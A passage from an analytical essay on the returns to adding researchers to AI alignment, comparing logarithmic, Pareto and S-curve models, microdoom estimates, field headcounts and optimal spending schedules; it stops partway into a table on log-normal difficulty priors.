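Alignment is younger than the fields in these studies, which had decades or centuries of work behind them. A square root might therefore describe its returns better for now, in which case the value of an extra researcher would fall less as the field grows than the logarithm implies. The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from the early phases of two disciplines in a single century. Also, in Cotton-Barratt's model, a field is young until researchers have worked through its easiest problems, however many years that takes.

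A small field may also contain groups that are too small. The survey of German research groups in *Are there scale economies in scientific production?* (2014) indicated increasing returns to scale at some sizes and at least constant returns at others, so some groups would have gained from growing. The field as a whole can still have diminishing returns, because its easy problems run out even as growing groups divide their labour better. A researcher who joins an undersized alignment team could therefore add more than the field's curve suggests.

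Whether the logarithmic law applies to alignment depends on how benefits are distributed among its problems. Cotton-Barratt excluded fields where one discovery far outweighs the rest, and for those recommended the model for a single problem of unknown difficulty, or perhaps a hybrid. People who expect misaligned agents to cause a catastrophe may think that preventing it is the only result that counts. In their view, alignment is close to a single problem, and most other findings matter only as steps towards solving it. The logarithmic curve then holds only in expectation.

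Others see many separate sources of risk, such as models that deceive their users, models that pursue a badly specified goal, and tests that miss dangerous behaviour. Each solution would remove some of the danger, so people could actually observe logarithmic returns across the field. Großmann objects that alignment has no difficulty D because the work will never be finished, but this does not undermine the many-problems view, which does not require that everything is eventually solved. A steady supply of new problems even makes the logarithm fit better.

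A hybrid is also plausible, with one central problem accounting for much of the value and many smaller ones for the rest. Expected returns are still logarithmic if both parts span the same range of effort, since the sum of two logarithmic curves is logarithmic. But the outcome is much less predictable than for a field of only small problems.

The assumption that benefit and difficulty are unrelated is harder to defend for alignment. A method that works only on today's systems is probably easier to find than one that would work on systems far more capable than people, and probably worth less. If a problem a hundred times harder were typically worth ten times as much, total benefit would rise with the square root of effort instead of its logarithm. The logarithmic model also assumes that the benefits of solving different problems add up, which they do not if a safe system needs every part of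 the solution at once.

In a field with many problems and a good measure of output, people can use the field's history to estimate the gain from each doubling of resources. In Cotton-Barratt's illustration, resources for medical research grow by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade. Each 3% increase therefore brings 0.6 months, and a doubling brings about 14 months. Alignment has no agreed measure of output comparable to months of healthy life. The number of papers would be a poor substitute if important results grow only as the square root of routine ones. A few good years could also be the peak of one of Wagner-Döbler's cycles. Estimates of the gain per doubling for alignment therefore rest mostly on judgement.

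## What the model says one more alignment researcher is worth

Nikola Jurkovic, who has organised university AI safety groups, estimated the value of one more AI safety career in a forum post, *Microdooms averted by working on AI Safety*. He called its models extremely naive and simple. He measured value in microdooms, each a one-in-a-million change in the probability of existential catastrophe. He assumed that 350 people worked on AI safety, that an "ideal" workforce of 100,000 would remove 20 percentage points of existential risk, and that the risk removed rises with the logarithm of the workforce. On those assumptions, one more career averts 49 microdooms.

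### Rebuilding the calculation

A curve that starts at zero when nobody works on the problem and reaches 20 points at 100,000 people reproduces his figure. With n people, the risk removed is

0.2 × ln(n + 1) ÷ ln(100,001),

and one more person adds the slope of that curve,

0.2 ÷ ((n + 1) × ln(100,001)).

For n = 350, one more researcher in the model reduces the risk from AI by 0.2 ÷ (351 × 11.51), or just over 49 in a million. Each doubling of the workforce reduces it by about 1.2 percentage points. The 0.2 is an absolute reduction, as in a fall from 70% to 50%, so the model makes sense only for someone who puts the initial risk at 20% or more.

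Jurkovic converted microdooms into lives and money. With eight billion people alive, one microdoom corresponds to 8,000 present lives. At $5,000 a life, roughly what the best charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell need to save one, a microdoom is worth $40 million, and a career that averts 49 of them is worth about $2 billion. The economist Charles Jones, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), starts from the roughly $10 million at which US policymakers value a life. If every life in the world were valued at that amount, one microdoom would be worth $80 billion and the career nearly $4 trillion. Jones concludes that spending 5% of GDP a year on reducing catastrophic risk could be justified, depending on how effective the spending is. Microdoom estimates try to quantify that effectiveness.

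### What the inputs hide

The curve starts at one person, so in the model the first 350 people have already removed 10 of the 20 points. If the first 100 people achieved nothing and logarithmic returns started after them, the 20 points would be spread over fewer doublings of the workforce, and the next career would avert 83 microdooms. If the present workforce had removed none of the 20 points, the next career would avert 101.

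| Workforce | Floor | Ideal size | Points removed at ideal size | Points already removed | Microdooms averted by one more person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 1 | 100,000 | 20 | 10.2 | 49 |
| 350 | 100 | 100,000 | 20 | 3.6 | 83 |
| 350 | 350 | 100,000 | 20 | 0 | 101 |
| 350 | 1 | 10,000 | 20 | 12.7 | 62 |
| 350 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 20 | 8.5 | 41 |
| 350 | 1 | 100,000 | 5 | 2.5 | 12 |
| 1,100 | 1 | 100,000 | 20 | 12.2 | 16 |

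The ideal size affects the answer least, even though it seems to be the most speculative input in the list. Raising it a hundredfold, from 10,000 to 1,000,000, lowers the answer by only a third. By contrast, doubling the points removed doubles the answer, and doubling the size of the workforce halves it.

The last row uses a September 2025 count of about 1,100 full-time equivalents, which cuts the value of one more researcher to a third. If the two headcounts are comparable, the model also implies that the growth from 350 to 1,100 people removed two percentage points of existential risk, a result nobody has a way to check.

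A more serious problem is that the model uses headcount where the theory requires cumulative effort. The two give the same answer only if everyone who will ever work on the problem starts now and stays until the deadline. In that case, a newcomer who joins 350 researchers supplies 1/351 of all the work. A commenter on *Microdooms averted by working on AI Safety* pointed out that the field would probably keep growing, so that many more people would eventually contribute.

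If the field grows by 25% a year, close to recent estimates, its total effort so far is five times the current year's work, or 1,750 researcher-years for a workforce of 350. After ten more years, the total reaches about 16,300. A newcomer who works for all ten years contributes ten researcher-years. If a doubling of total effort is still worth 1.2 percentage points, they avert 11 microdooms instead of 49.

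With 1,100 people today, the same newcomer averts about 3.4 microdooms. If the deadline is only three years away, they avert 4.9, even though they work for three years instead of ten, because the field's total effort by the deadline shrinks by more than their career does, to about 10,700 researcher-years. This assumes that a doubling of effort is worth the same under both deadlines. Someone who thinks three years is too short for any solution would give a doubling less value.

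Jurkovic also tried a linear model, in which growing the field from 350 to 10,000 people lowers the risk of doom by ten percentage points and each of the 9,650 newcomers averts about 10 microdooms. If returns were logarithmic and the total reduction were the same, the first newcomer would avert 85 microdooms and the last about 3. Averaging over future recruits would then undervalue the next recruit, and averaging over everyone already in the field would overvalue that recruit.

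### From averages to doublings

A commenter on the 2022 estimate of one career's impact noticed this overvaluation and suggested counting in doublings instead. He guessed that one more doubling might reduce the remaining risk by 5% to 10%, and thought the results might be similar to the original ones but somewhat smaller. If disaster is likely when nobody does anything, each doubling can reduce the risk by more.

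If each doubling removes 10% of the remaining risk, rather than a fixed number of percentage points, ten doublings leave 35% of the original risk, and no number of doublings removes it all. This is exactly the Pareto model of a problem's difficulty, with a shape parameter α of 0.152 for a 10% reduction and 0.074 for 5%. The value of a researcher then also depends on the size of the risk, since 10% of a 50% risk is five percentage points and 10% of a 1% risk is a tenth of a point.

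The career estimate's author responded with a different correction, in which the value of each additional researcher decays exponentially with the size of the field. Users set the rate of decay by estimating how much of its effect the field would lose if it were half as large. If they answer a quarter, the exponential curve makes the next researcher worth 27% as much as the average one, while a logarithm fitted to the same answer gives 36%. The choice of curve hardly matters for one career, but it matters a lot for the whole field, because doubling the field would add 25% to its effect under the logarithm and only 11% under the exponential, which has a ceiling 12.5% above the present level.

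Another reader thought the correction nitpicky, arguing that someone who joins today joins a small community, so ignoring marginal effects would if anything make the estimate too low. That would be right if a researcher's value depended on the field's size when they joined. But for a threshold problem with a deadline, it depends on the total effort by the deadline, and a researcher-year counts the same whether it is done early or late.

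The same reader had a better argument against the logarithm itself, about an outstanding researcher who could succeed only with a whole organisation around them. If the organisation amounts to a hundred times as much talent, that is just under seven doublings. If each doubling adds next to nothing, seven of them do too, so a logarithmic model fitted to the lone researcher's chances underestimates the organisation's. Anyone who holds this view would need a curve with a steep section somewhere in the middle. Deciding where to put that section requires detailed knowledge of the research, which a general model was meant to do without.

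### A calculator from 2026

A first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania built a more elaborate version in 2026 to decide between a career in AI safety and one in business with large donations to charity. Aiming for a cautious lower bound, the student started with a 0.75% risk of AI catastrophe and assumed that each doubling of effort removes 5% of that risk. The student expected to graduate in 2029 and work for 3.6 years before AGI arrived, but counted those years as 1.7 because junior researchers produce less than average. The calculator sets the field's total effort at 15,000 researcher-years and includes a 30% factor for the chance that someone equally good would otherwise have taken the job.

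These inputs multiply to 0.018 microdooms, about 2,700 times less than Jurkovic's 49. The gap is the product of three factors. A doubling is worth 32 times less, mainly because the starting risk is so low. The newcomer's share of a doubling is 25 times smaller, because the calculator compares 1.7 adjusted researcher-years with the field's total effort instead of one person with a headcount. The chance of being replaced accounts for the remaining factor of 3.3.

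Even this tiny number looks valuable once the calculator counts the roughly 90 billion future people at stake, a figure already discounted for other causes of extinction and for the chance that humanity recovers. The calculator also lowers the value of donating to prevent malaria deaths. Saving a child achieves less if AGI would soon have ended poverty anyway, or if the child dies in an AI catastrophe two years later, so the cost of saving a life rises from $4,000 to $5,400. The student reported a total of $13.6 million for the career, or about $5 million a year. The rounded inputs in the published explanation yield about $9 million in total.

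Two of the inputs had more basic errors. The student had attributed the 0.75% risk to Samotsvety, a forecasting group, but a member pointed out that the group's 2022 estimate was 25%. The student had also cited a January 2026 AGI forecast by the group, but no such forecast existed, and its actual forecast was three years older. The student had used an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, to find sources, do calculations and help with drafting, and could not say where the 0.75% had come from. In a correction, the student warned that other figures were probably wrong too, and endorsed the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

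Replacing 0.75% with 25% and changing nothing else raises the result 33-fold, to 0.6 microdooms. The mistake in this one input changed the estimate by more than most disputes about the shape of the curve would. It happened to lower the estimate, which is the safe direction for a lower bound, but nothing in the method would have caught an error that raised it.

Neither calculation accounts for research that does harm. One critic of the calculator argued that much past safety research made AI easier to commercialise and so sped up its development. The student suggested a 90% chance that doubling the field cuts risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises risk by 10%, for an expected cut of 8%. If the two outcomes were equally likely, the expected change in risk would be zero. The critic replied that adjusting the inputs mattered less than having a theory of why past work had been harmful and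 how to avoid repeating the harm.

### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

All of these estimates multiply the same few quantities. Cotton-Barratt noticed this in his own formula for the benefit of research on a problem of unknown difficulty,

k × B ÷ z,

where B is the benefit of a solution, z is the total effort so far and k is a constant that sets how quickly the chance of success rises. GiveWell and 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, had already been choosing causes with an informal model of three factors: how large a problem is (scale), how little work it has received (neglectedness) and how readily it yields to more work (tractability). Scale corresponds to B, neglectedness to 1/z and tractability to k. Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce the three factors, and he took the match as some evidence that they are sound. The formula also gave a numerical meaning to tractability,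 which had been the vaguest of them.

In Jurkovic's calculation, B is the 20 points of risk, 1/z is 1/351 and k is 1 ÷ ln(100,001), or 0.087. If k were always one divided by a logarithm, tractability would rarely differ between problems by more than about a factor of ten, and people choosing a cause should pay more attention to scale and neglectedness.

But k has two more parts. One is p, the probability that the problem can ever be solved with a reasonable amount of work, which is close to zero for a perpetual motion machine. The other, which Cotton-Barratt writes as θ, adjusts for whether a solution is plausible at the present level of effort. Sending people to other stars may be possible, but nobody will manage it soon, so θ is tiny. Both factors multiply the value of a researcher directly, without a logarithm to reduce their effect. For alignment, someone who thinks the problem is probably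 insoluble assigns a low p, and someone who thinks useful work cannot begin until much more capable systems exist assigns a low θ. Either belief can lower the value of a researcher a hundredfold, and the choice of upper bound for the box matters far less.

The formula also explains why the calculators disagree so much about neglectedness, which should be the easiest factor to measure. Annual spending, headcount and cumulative effort are all reasonable measures of how much work a problem receives, but they differ by factors of five or more in a growing field. An estimate is consistent only if it uses the measure its k was chosen for.

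### Bringing a solution forward or meeting a deadline

The meaning of B depends on what happens if the research comes late. Cotton-Barratt derived his formula for problems such as fusion, where extra research mainly makes the solution arrive sooner.

When others are also funding the work, and spend R in the year of the solution, one extra dollar moves the solution forward by 1/R of a year. Fusion receives about $5 billion a year in his illustration, and a solution would be worth $1,000 billion a year. With a 50% chance of success by the time effort has grown a hundredfold, he estimated the value of an extra dollar as

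0.5 × 1,000 ÷ (5 × ln 100),

or about $22. Here B is one year's benefit, and the field's annual spending takes the place of its accumulated total.

His contrasting case is a cypher that someone wants to break to read a single message. The techniques will not be useful again, so there is no stream of benefits to bring forward and the analysis needs a more direct model. An alignment solution needed by a deadline is closer to this case. B is the whole value of avoiding catastrophe, and an extra researcher-year secures it only if the field would otherwise have fallen short by less than one researcher-year.

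An extra researcher-year can have a similar expected value on problems with and without a deadline, but the outcomes look very different. In a field that does 200 researcher-years of work a year, it brings a solution that arrives this year forward by just under two days. If the field grows by 25% a year and the solution takes ten years, it brings the date forward by less than five hours. That is a small but fairly dependable gain on any problem that people eventually solve. On a problem with a deadline, the same researcher-year almost certainly changes nothing, but there is a very small chance that it decides whether people solve the problem in time.

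On a deadline problem, the model can also compare delay with adding researchers. If a field of 1,100 people growing at 25% a year gained one extra year before the arrival of dangerous AI, its total effort by the deadline would rise by a quarter, or about a third of a doubling. At 1.2 points per doubling, that removes 0.39 points of risk, or about 3,900 microdooms. With a deadline three years away, about 900 newcomers would have to join now and work until the deadline to add as much effort. If governments stopped AI development until someone solved alignment, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants, there would be no deadline. Extra research would then bring forward the benefits of safe AI, and its value would be more like that of fusion research.

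Cotton-Barratt's estimates for a field with several funders assume that others do not respond to the extra work. A newcomer may attract others by showing that the field is worthwhile, or discourage them by using up the best opportunities. Jurkovic's critics thought managers' time might also be the limit, so that one hire could push someone better into less useful work. If the problem would have been solved in time anyway, the newcomer's work still frees someone else's later effort for other uses. Cotton-Barratt discounted the value of these freed resources because other people decide how to spend them, and found that including them would rarely change the total by more than a factor of two.

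### Taking the numbers literally

Jurkovic wrote that if GiveWell wanted only to save as many lives as possible, its recommendations would probably consist entirely of AI safety organisations. Replies cited an argument Holden Karnofsky made in 2011, while working at GiveWell. He thought it was a mistake to act on an expected value calculated from an explicit formula with guessed inputs, even if the guesses are unbiased. He argued that people should combine the estimate with a prior belief about how much good such actions usually do, and that rougher estimates should change that belief less.

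Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone's best guess before seeing any calculation is that a career in the field averts 0.1 microdooms, with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. Then they read an estimate of 49. If they think its typical error is also a factor of ten, they should move halfway on a logarithmic scale, to 2.2. If they think its typical error is a factor of a hundred, they should move only a fifth of the way, to 0.35. The larger error is easy to believe, because two calculations of the value of a career differ by a factor of 2,700. An older AI safety model, cited by a commenter on *Microdooms averted by working on AI Safety*, also gave a wide range for the cost of saving a present life, from $16 to $12,000.

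Karnofsky did not expect people to do this calculation, because he doubted that they could usually make the adjustment by formula. He relied on GiveWell's experience that the longer it looked into a cost-effectiveness estimate, the more unwarranted optimism it found. That experience came from global health, where charities can observe whether children survive. The commenter who raised his argument thought that estimates for AI safety, which get almost no such feedback, deserved even more scepticism.

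The objection is weakest in its choice of prior. We have no record of what past careers in preventing human extinction typically achieved, so a sceptic who starts from 0.1 microdooms is also guessing. Someone who starts from 10 would reach a very different answer from the same evidence. Karnofsky's argument shows that people should not choose a career based only on the estimate of 49 microdooms, however precise it looks, but the true figure could still be large.

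Jurkovic defended the microdoom as a unit that lets people compare projects even if they disagree about whether the future will hold 10^20 people or 10^40. A reader replied that the unit refers to total existential risk, so two people who agree about how much a project lowers the risk over the next ten years may still disagree a hundredfold about how many microdooms it averts, if one expects the dangerous period to last a hundred times longer.

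The value of a microdoom also depends on how long the dangerous period lasts. Jurkovic equated one with a millionth of the entire future. The philosopher David Thorstad has challenged the idea that slightly reducing the chance of extinction has astronomical value, in a paper that Harris (2023) condensed for a general audience in *Summary*. One consideration is that reducing this century's risk is worth less if later centuries are also dangerous. If every century carries a 20% risk of extinction, humanity can expect to survive only four more centuries after this one, and if every century carries a 1% risk it can expect 99. Lowering this century's risk by one in a million is worth about 25 times as much in the safer world. People who believe the risk from AI is very high can therefore reach the largest valuations only if they also believe it will fall sharply once alignment is solved.

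Comparisons within the field avoid much of this doubt. When the workforce rises from 350 to 1,100, a newcomer's value falls by a factor of about three. This holds whether the ideal workforce would reduce risk by 20 percentage points or 2, and whatever a life is worth, because those guesses appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel. They don't cancel when a funder decides whether another researcher is still worth a salary, or when a student chooses between working on alignment and malaria.

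## What the model implies for the size and growth of the field

A funder deciding whether one more researcher is worth a salary is also deciding how large the field should be. Logarithmic returns do not give a headcount that would be enough, because every doubling of the field adds the same benefit. (Jurkovic's ideal workforce of 100,000 was a starting assumption.) But each doubling takes twice as many new researchers as the one before.

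### Where benefit meets cost

Call V the value of having a solution by the deadline and c the cost of a researcher-year, both in dollars. In the box model, the next researcher-year is worth V ÷ (z × w), where w is the width of the difficulty prior on the natural-logarithm scale. Hiring pays until that value falls to c, which happens at a total effort of

z* = V ÷ (c × w).

The best total doubles if the stakes double and halves if the width of the prior doubles. Suppose the prior for the invented problem spans five orders of magnitude, a solution is worth $100 billion, and a researcher-year costs $200,000. The best total is then about 43,000 researcher-years, which cost $8.7 billion. If researchers cost twice as much, the best total would be half as large, but the budget would stay at $8.7 billion because c × z* equals V ÷ w.

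The result is a total number of researcher-years, so the headcount depends on the time left. A total of 43,000 means 4,300 people if the deadline is ten years away, and more than 14,000 if it is three years away.

The formula does not hold in two cases. If z* exceeds y, the field should stop at y, where success is already certain. If z* is less than about 2.7 times x, the whole effort would cost more than its expected benefit, so it should not begin.

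For alignment, Jurkovic's 1.2 percentage points per doubling of effort equal 1.7 points for each 2.7-fold increase. At his $40 million per microdoom, the best total budget is about $700 billion. That would pay for 2.3 million researcher-years at an assumed $300,000 each, hundreds of times the total done so far. If each life is valued at $10 million, the best budget rises to about $1,400 trillion, more than ten years of world output. No society could spend that much, so the calculation has to account for each remaining dollar becoming more valuable as people spend more.

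### One funder and no deadline

Cotton-Barratt derived a similar rule for problems such as fusion. He imagined a single funder choosing between spending a dollar on research now and holding it for a year. Spending it now adds k/z to the chance of having the solution this year, which is worth kB/z if B is the benefit of having it a year sooner. Holding the dollar earns interest at a rate i. Either way the same amount of research has happened by the end of next year, so everything after that cancels. The two options are equally good when

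z = kB ÷ i.

He set k at 1/15, which fits someone who expects at least a 50% chance of success by the time effort has grown a thousandfold. At a 3% interest rate, total spending to date should then be about twice the yearly benefit. For someone who expects a two-thirds chance of success by the time effort has grown a hundredfold, he put total spending at about four times the yearly benefit, although the formula gives nearly five.

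If the benefit grows at the interest rate and funding rises smoothly, annual spending should be about k × B. With his illustrative inputs for fusion, that is $109 billion a year, 22 times the $5 billion he assumed the world was spending. He also estimated that one extra dollar would bring $22 of benefit. The two ratios match because, when returns are logarithmic, the marginal benefit-cost ratio equals optimal spending divided by current spending.

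His derivation assumes that a funder can move research freely from one year to the next. He accepted that this is only a first approximation, because the work depends on a pool of willing people, and labour is less flexible than money.

### How many people work on AI safety

Stephen McAleese estimated the field's size in 2022 and again in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). He listed organisations and guessed the number of FTEs at each from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications.

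| | Technical FTEs | Non-technical FTEs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| 2025 | 600 | 500 | 1,100 |

The 2025 count for technical AI safety is 604 people at 67 active organisations. The largest groups are at the UK's AI Security Institute (50), Anthropic (40), the evaluation group METR (31) and Google DeepMind (30). An exponential curve fitted to the technical data since 2010 grows by 21% a year, which doubles the headcount every 3.6 years. At that rate there would be about 730 technical FTEs by autumn 2026.

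The growth rate is probably too low, because it was fitted to data that give every organisation its present staff from the year it was founded. Google DeepMind, for example, is listed with 30 safety researchers in 2010. One reader who was around in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people were then working on existential risk from AI, compared with about 50 in the data, and McAleese agreed that his own figure was too high. Growth between his two counts of technical researchers is 26% a year, although the second count includes organisations that he missed in the first.

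The size of the field is uncertain too. Another reader noticed that McAleese's figures for past years keep rising as he discovers people who had been in the field all along, and inferred that the present count might be 50% to 100% too low. He also left out staff at AI companies who work on safety only some of the time. The non-technical count, however, may be too high, because it includes 50 FTEs at the European AI Office and 15 at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which both work on much besides catastrophic risk. An undercount by a constant factor would matter less to the model than it seems. If the field has always been twice as large as estimated, it has still gone through the same number of doublings at the same speed, but one more researcher is worth half as much.

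Capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful, may be growing faster than safety research. One reader estimated its growth at 30% to 40% a year. At 35%, the number of technical safety researchers per capabilities researcher would halve in a little over six years. The basic model leaves out this ratio because it treats D as fixed whatever capabilities researchers do.

McAleese also looked for comparable projects. His figures, which he got from ChatGPT with web search, include about 3,000 researchers for the Human Genome Project, 2,000 for the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine and 3,000 on site at the physics laboratory CERN. He concluded that a few thousand talented people can make progress on a major technical problem. But all of these projects succeeded or are still running, so they are a poor guide to how much effort a problem of unknown difficulty needs.

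Someone replied that having too few resources would be much worse than having too many. The logarithmic model supports this when the stakes are very uncertain. The expected benefit of adding resources is proportional to V ÷ w, so the best total is the average of the totals that would be best for each possible level of stakes. If the right total is equally likely to be 1,000 or 100,000 researcher-years, the field should aim for 50,500, far above the geometric mean of 10,000.

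### What a tenfold larger field would buy

If total effort by the deadline were ten times as large, the chance of a solution would rise by 33 percentage points under a prior over difficulty that spans three orders of magnitude, and by 17 points under a prior that spans six. Making the workforce ten times larger would raise the chance by less, because it would not increase the work already done.

Assuming 21% growth, technical researchers have done about 3,500 researcher-years of work to date. The table compares a field that keeps growing at that rate with one that immediately becomes ten times larger and then grows at the same rate, assuming all the totals fall within the prior's range.

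| Years to deadline | Increase in total effort | Points added, three orders wide | Points added, six orders wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 times | 14 | 7 |
| 3 | 4.9 times | 23 | 12 |
| 10 | 8.7 times | 31 | 16 |

Over ten years, the larger field would add about 180,000 researcher-years, costing $54 billion at $300,000 each. That expansion pays for itself if a solution is worth more than $170 billion under the narrower prior, or $340 billion under the wider one. Anyone who thinks misaligned AI could kill everyone would put the value far above both figures, so the width of the prior hardly affects the decision to expand, though it matters more to someone comparing alignment with another cause.

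In the model, the field's growth rate matters as well as its size. Cotton-Barratt showed that when funding grows at a constant rate, the box model implies a constant chance of success each year until effort reaches the top of the range. At 21% growth, that chance is 2.8 percentage points a year if the range extends three orders of magnitude above present effort, and 1.4 points if it extends six. Doubling the headcount once raises total effort by at most a factor of two, but a permanently higher growth rate raises the chance of success in every later year.

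The field cannot keep growing at 21% a year through the whole range. Crossing three orders of magnitude would take 36 years and bring the field to 600,000 people, which a human workforce might conceivably supply. Crossing six would take 72 years and require 600 million people, which is more than a human workforce could supply.

### Jones on the share of GDP

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Charles Jones allows for money becoming more precious as people spend more of it. A representative person divides income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction, which arrives at the end of a period of about ten years. If each of N people spends x, the risk is

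δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx).

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, and α sets how effective spending is. Jones chose α based on the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate. In his baseline, the risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and spending a year's GDP eliminates half of the removable part. The baseline values a life at $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption, and gives no weight to future generations.

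The best policy in this baseline is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If only a fifth of the risk is removable, the best spending falls to 5.9% of GDP. If people also value one future generation as large as the present one, it rises to 29.5%. Jones then drew the main inputs at random ten million times. The best spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the draws. It was zero in 33% of them, because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

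The baseline inputs do not seem to support these large shares. Spending a year's GDP reduces risk by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth $25,000 a person at $10 million a life, but a year's GDP is about $85,000 a person. Spending therefore costs more than it is worth even at the start, when it is most effective. The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version. The equations use ten years of spending to calculate the reduction in risk but only one year to calculate the cost to each person.

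Charging for all ten years is equivalent to dividing the risk by ten, and at a 1% risk the best spending is then zero. If the initial risk is 10%, the best spending is again 15.8%, and if it is 5%, the best spending is 8.3%. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimates were 5% or 10%, depending on the question, so his conclusion still holds for people who share those estimates. The random draws have the same problem, since none of them used a risk above 2% in the main version. In an article for Stanford's business school by Gilson (2026), Jones said he could not give the exact right number.

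Jones's curve also differs in shape from a logarithm. At low spending it is almost straight, so doubling a small budget nearly doubles the risk removed. If 1,100 people cost $330 million a year, ten years of their work comes to about 0.01% of one year's US GDP and removes about 0.4 microdooms in total on Jones's baseline curve. On Jurkovic's logarithm, a workforce of the same size removes more than 100,000. The two curves differ so much because Jones calibrated his to what a whole year's GDP would achieve and gave the first few billion dollars no special advantage, while the earliest work has the greatest value on a logarithm. Nobody has data from the range between them.

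### Cook and Corlouer on how fast to spend

A funder with a fixed stock of money must also decide when to spend it. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled a single funder who controls all the money earmarked for AI risk, about $4 billion by their estimate. Each year the funder divides it between research, influence over AI developers, and savings that earn a return.

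A year's spending on research adds the spending raised to the power 0.3 to the stock of research, which also loses 3% a year as old work becomes irrelevant. Doubling a year's spending therefore produces 23% more research, and a tenfold increase only doubles it. Influence has an exponent of 0.2 and fades much faster. The two stocks combine into a single measure of preparedness, S, and if AGI arrives at that moment the chance of success is

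1 ÷ (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀))).

This S-shaped curve starts flat, is steepest at S₀, where success and failure are equally likely, and flattens again near certainty. The constant l sets how steep it is. Cook and Corlouer searched numerically for the spending schedule with the highest chance of success, averaged over possible arrival dates for AGI. The table gives the approximate share of capital that the best schedule spends each year up to 2030.

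| Difficulty | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

They estimated that funders were spending at most 3% a year. Switching from a constant 4% to the best schedule raised the chance of success by 39% in relative terms in the medium case with a 2030 median, but by less than 2% in the hard case with a 2050 median. When AGI is far off and the problem is hard, a funder loses little by waiting. In a later simulation with random inputs, the best constant rate was a more modest 4% to 6% a year, and the best schedule with a change in 2030 was about 8% until then and 6% afterwards. In a follow-up, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) found that a funder would gain 40% by changing the schedule to match after moving from near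 certainty in medium timelines to near certainty in short ones.

In this model, the chance of success was 4.4% with a hundredth of the assumed capital, 9.2% with a tenth, 31.7% with the full amount and 66.8% with ten times as much. The three tenfold steps add 5, 22 and 35 percentage points, whereas logarithmic returns to money would make them equal. A small field is on the lower part of the S-curve, which gets steeper as preparedness increases, so the next doubling looks better than the last one. This conclusion is only credible if one has some idea where S₀ lies. Cook and Corlouer had to guess its value, and the box model is meant for people who think they cannot make such a guess.

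Many of the other inputs are also guesses. Cook wrote that he had spent at least five minutes on each of the model's roughly 40 adjustable parameters, and sometimes no more. More than half of the $32 billion he attributed to donors in effective altruism, the movement that pays for much of this work, was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX collapsed weeks after the paper appeared. In the paper's sensitivity test, halving the funder's capital lowers the chance of success from 31.7% to 21.9%. Slower growth in capital also lowers the best spending rate, though it stays above the actual rate.

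The model's developers thought its biggest weakness was its treatment of research that other people pay for. Leaving this research out does no harm if there is little of it, and the funder's schedule hardly matters if there is a lot, so the difficult cases are in between.

### What limits fast growth

With a deadline, the logarithmic model favours hiring everyone at once, because people hired earlier contribute more researcher-years. But new researchers need supervision. At 21% growth, with nobody leaving, about one researcher in six is in their first year. That share would be one in two if the field doubled in a year, and nine in ten if it grew tenfold. Managers' time, a constraint Jurkovic's critics raised, would then be the limiting factor. Newcomers may also be less productive on average than existing researchers.

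Money can run into similar limits. Cook and Corlouer thought that funders lacked the staff to vet proposals, and that few projects could absorb large sums and still produce good results. They expected these limits to ease as grantmakers started new projects, but their model keeps diminishing returns constant over time.

Some research also has to happen in sequence. A result may open several questions that people can work on in parallel, or leave everyone waiting for one hard problem that only a few can solve. New researchers also have more to read as results accumulate. Cook and Corlouer included a parameter for whether research gets cheaper or more expensive as the stock of research grows, and set it to zero because they could not tell which effect was stronger. Whether they raised or lowered it, the best schedule was to spend faster. They found this less surprising for parallel research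 than for serial research, and left the serial case for later work.

Their exponent of 0.3 is a reason not to rush, since a funder who spends a sum over two years gets 62% more research than one who spends it all in one year. If the same exponent applied to the whole field, ten times as many researchers would produce only twice as much research each year. The gain from a tenfold larger field would then fall from as much as 33 points to about 10 under the prior three orders of magnitude wide, and from 17 to 5 under the wider one.

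But the exponent penalises the amount spent in a year, however gradually the field reached that level. A field that grew tenfold over twelve years, at 21% a year, would get the same low return per dollar as one that grew tenfold overnight, even though it had time to train supervisors. Jones's model has no penalty for speed, since only total spending over the period affects the risk. To capture the limit that managers face, a model would need a penalty that depends on the growth rate. That penalty would matter most with a deadline a few years away, when there is the strongest reason to grow quickly and the least time to train anyone.

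## How the width and tails of the difficulty estimate change the answer

Cotton-Barratt expected a poor guess about difficulty to change estimates like these by no more than a factor of ten or so, because the guess is inside a logarithm.

The box model supports his claim. Its gain per doubling is 30.1 percentage points divided by the width of the prior in orders of magnitude. That is 10 points for a prior three orders wide and 5 points for one six orders wide, so making the range a thousand times wider only halves the gain. However, the box model gives equal probability to every order of magnitude within its bounds and zero probability to anything outside them, and few people's beliefs look like that. Cotton-Barratt asked in 2014 what a log-normal distribution would change, but left the question open.

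### A bell curve in place of the box

A log-normal distribution is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Its shape depends on a spread, s, measured in orders of magnitude. With s = 1, the true difficulty has about a two-thirds chance of lying within a factor of ten of the median, in either direction. With s = 2, the same two thirds covers a factor of a hundred in either direction. If the median lies d orders of magnitude above present effort, the gain per doubling in percentage points is

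(12 ÷ s) × e^(−d² ÷ 2s²).

This is the rate for small additions, such as one career. A full doubling of the field adds somewhat more where the curve is rising steeply. For example, it adds 2.2 points instead of 1.6 when s = 1 and d = 2.

| Median difficulty, as a multiple of present effort | d | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
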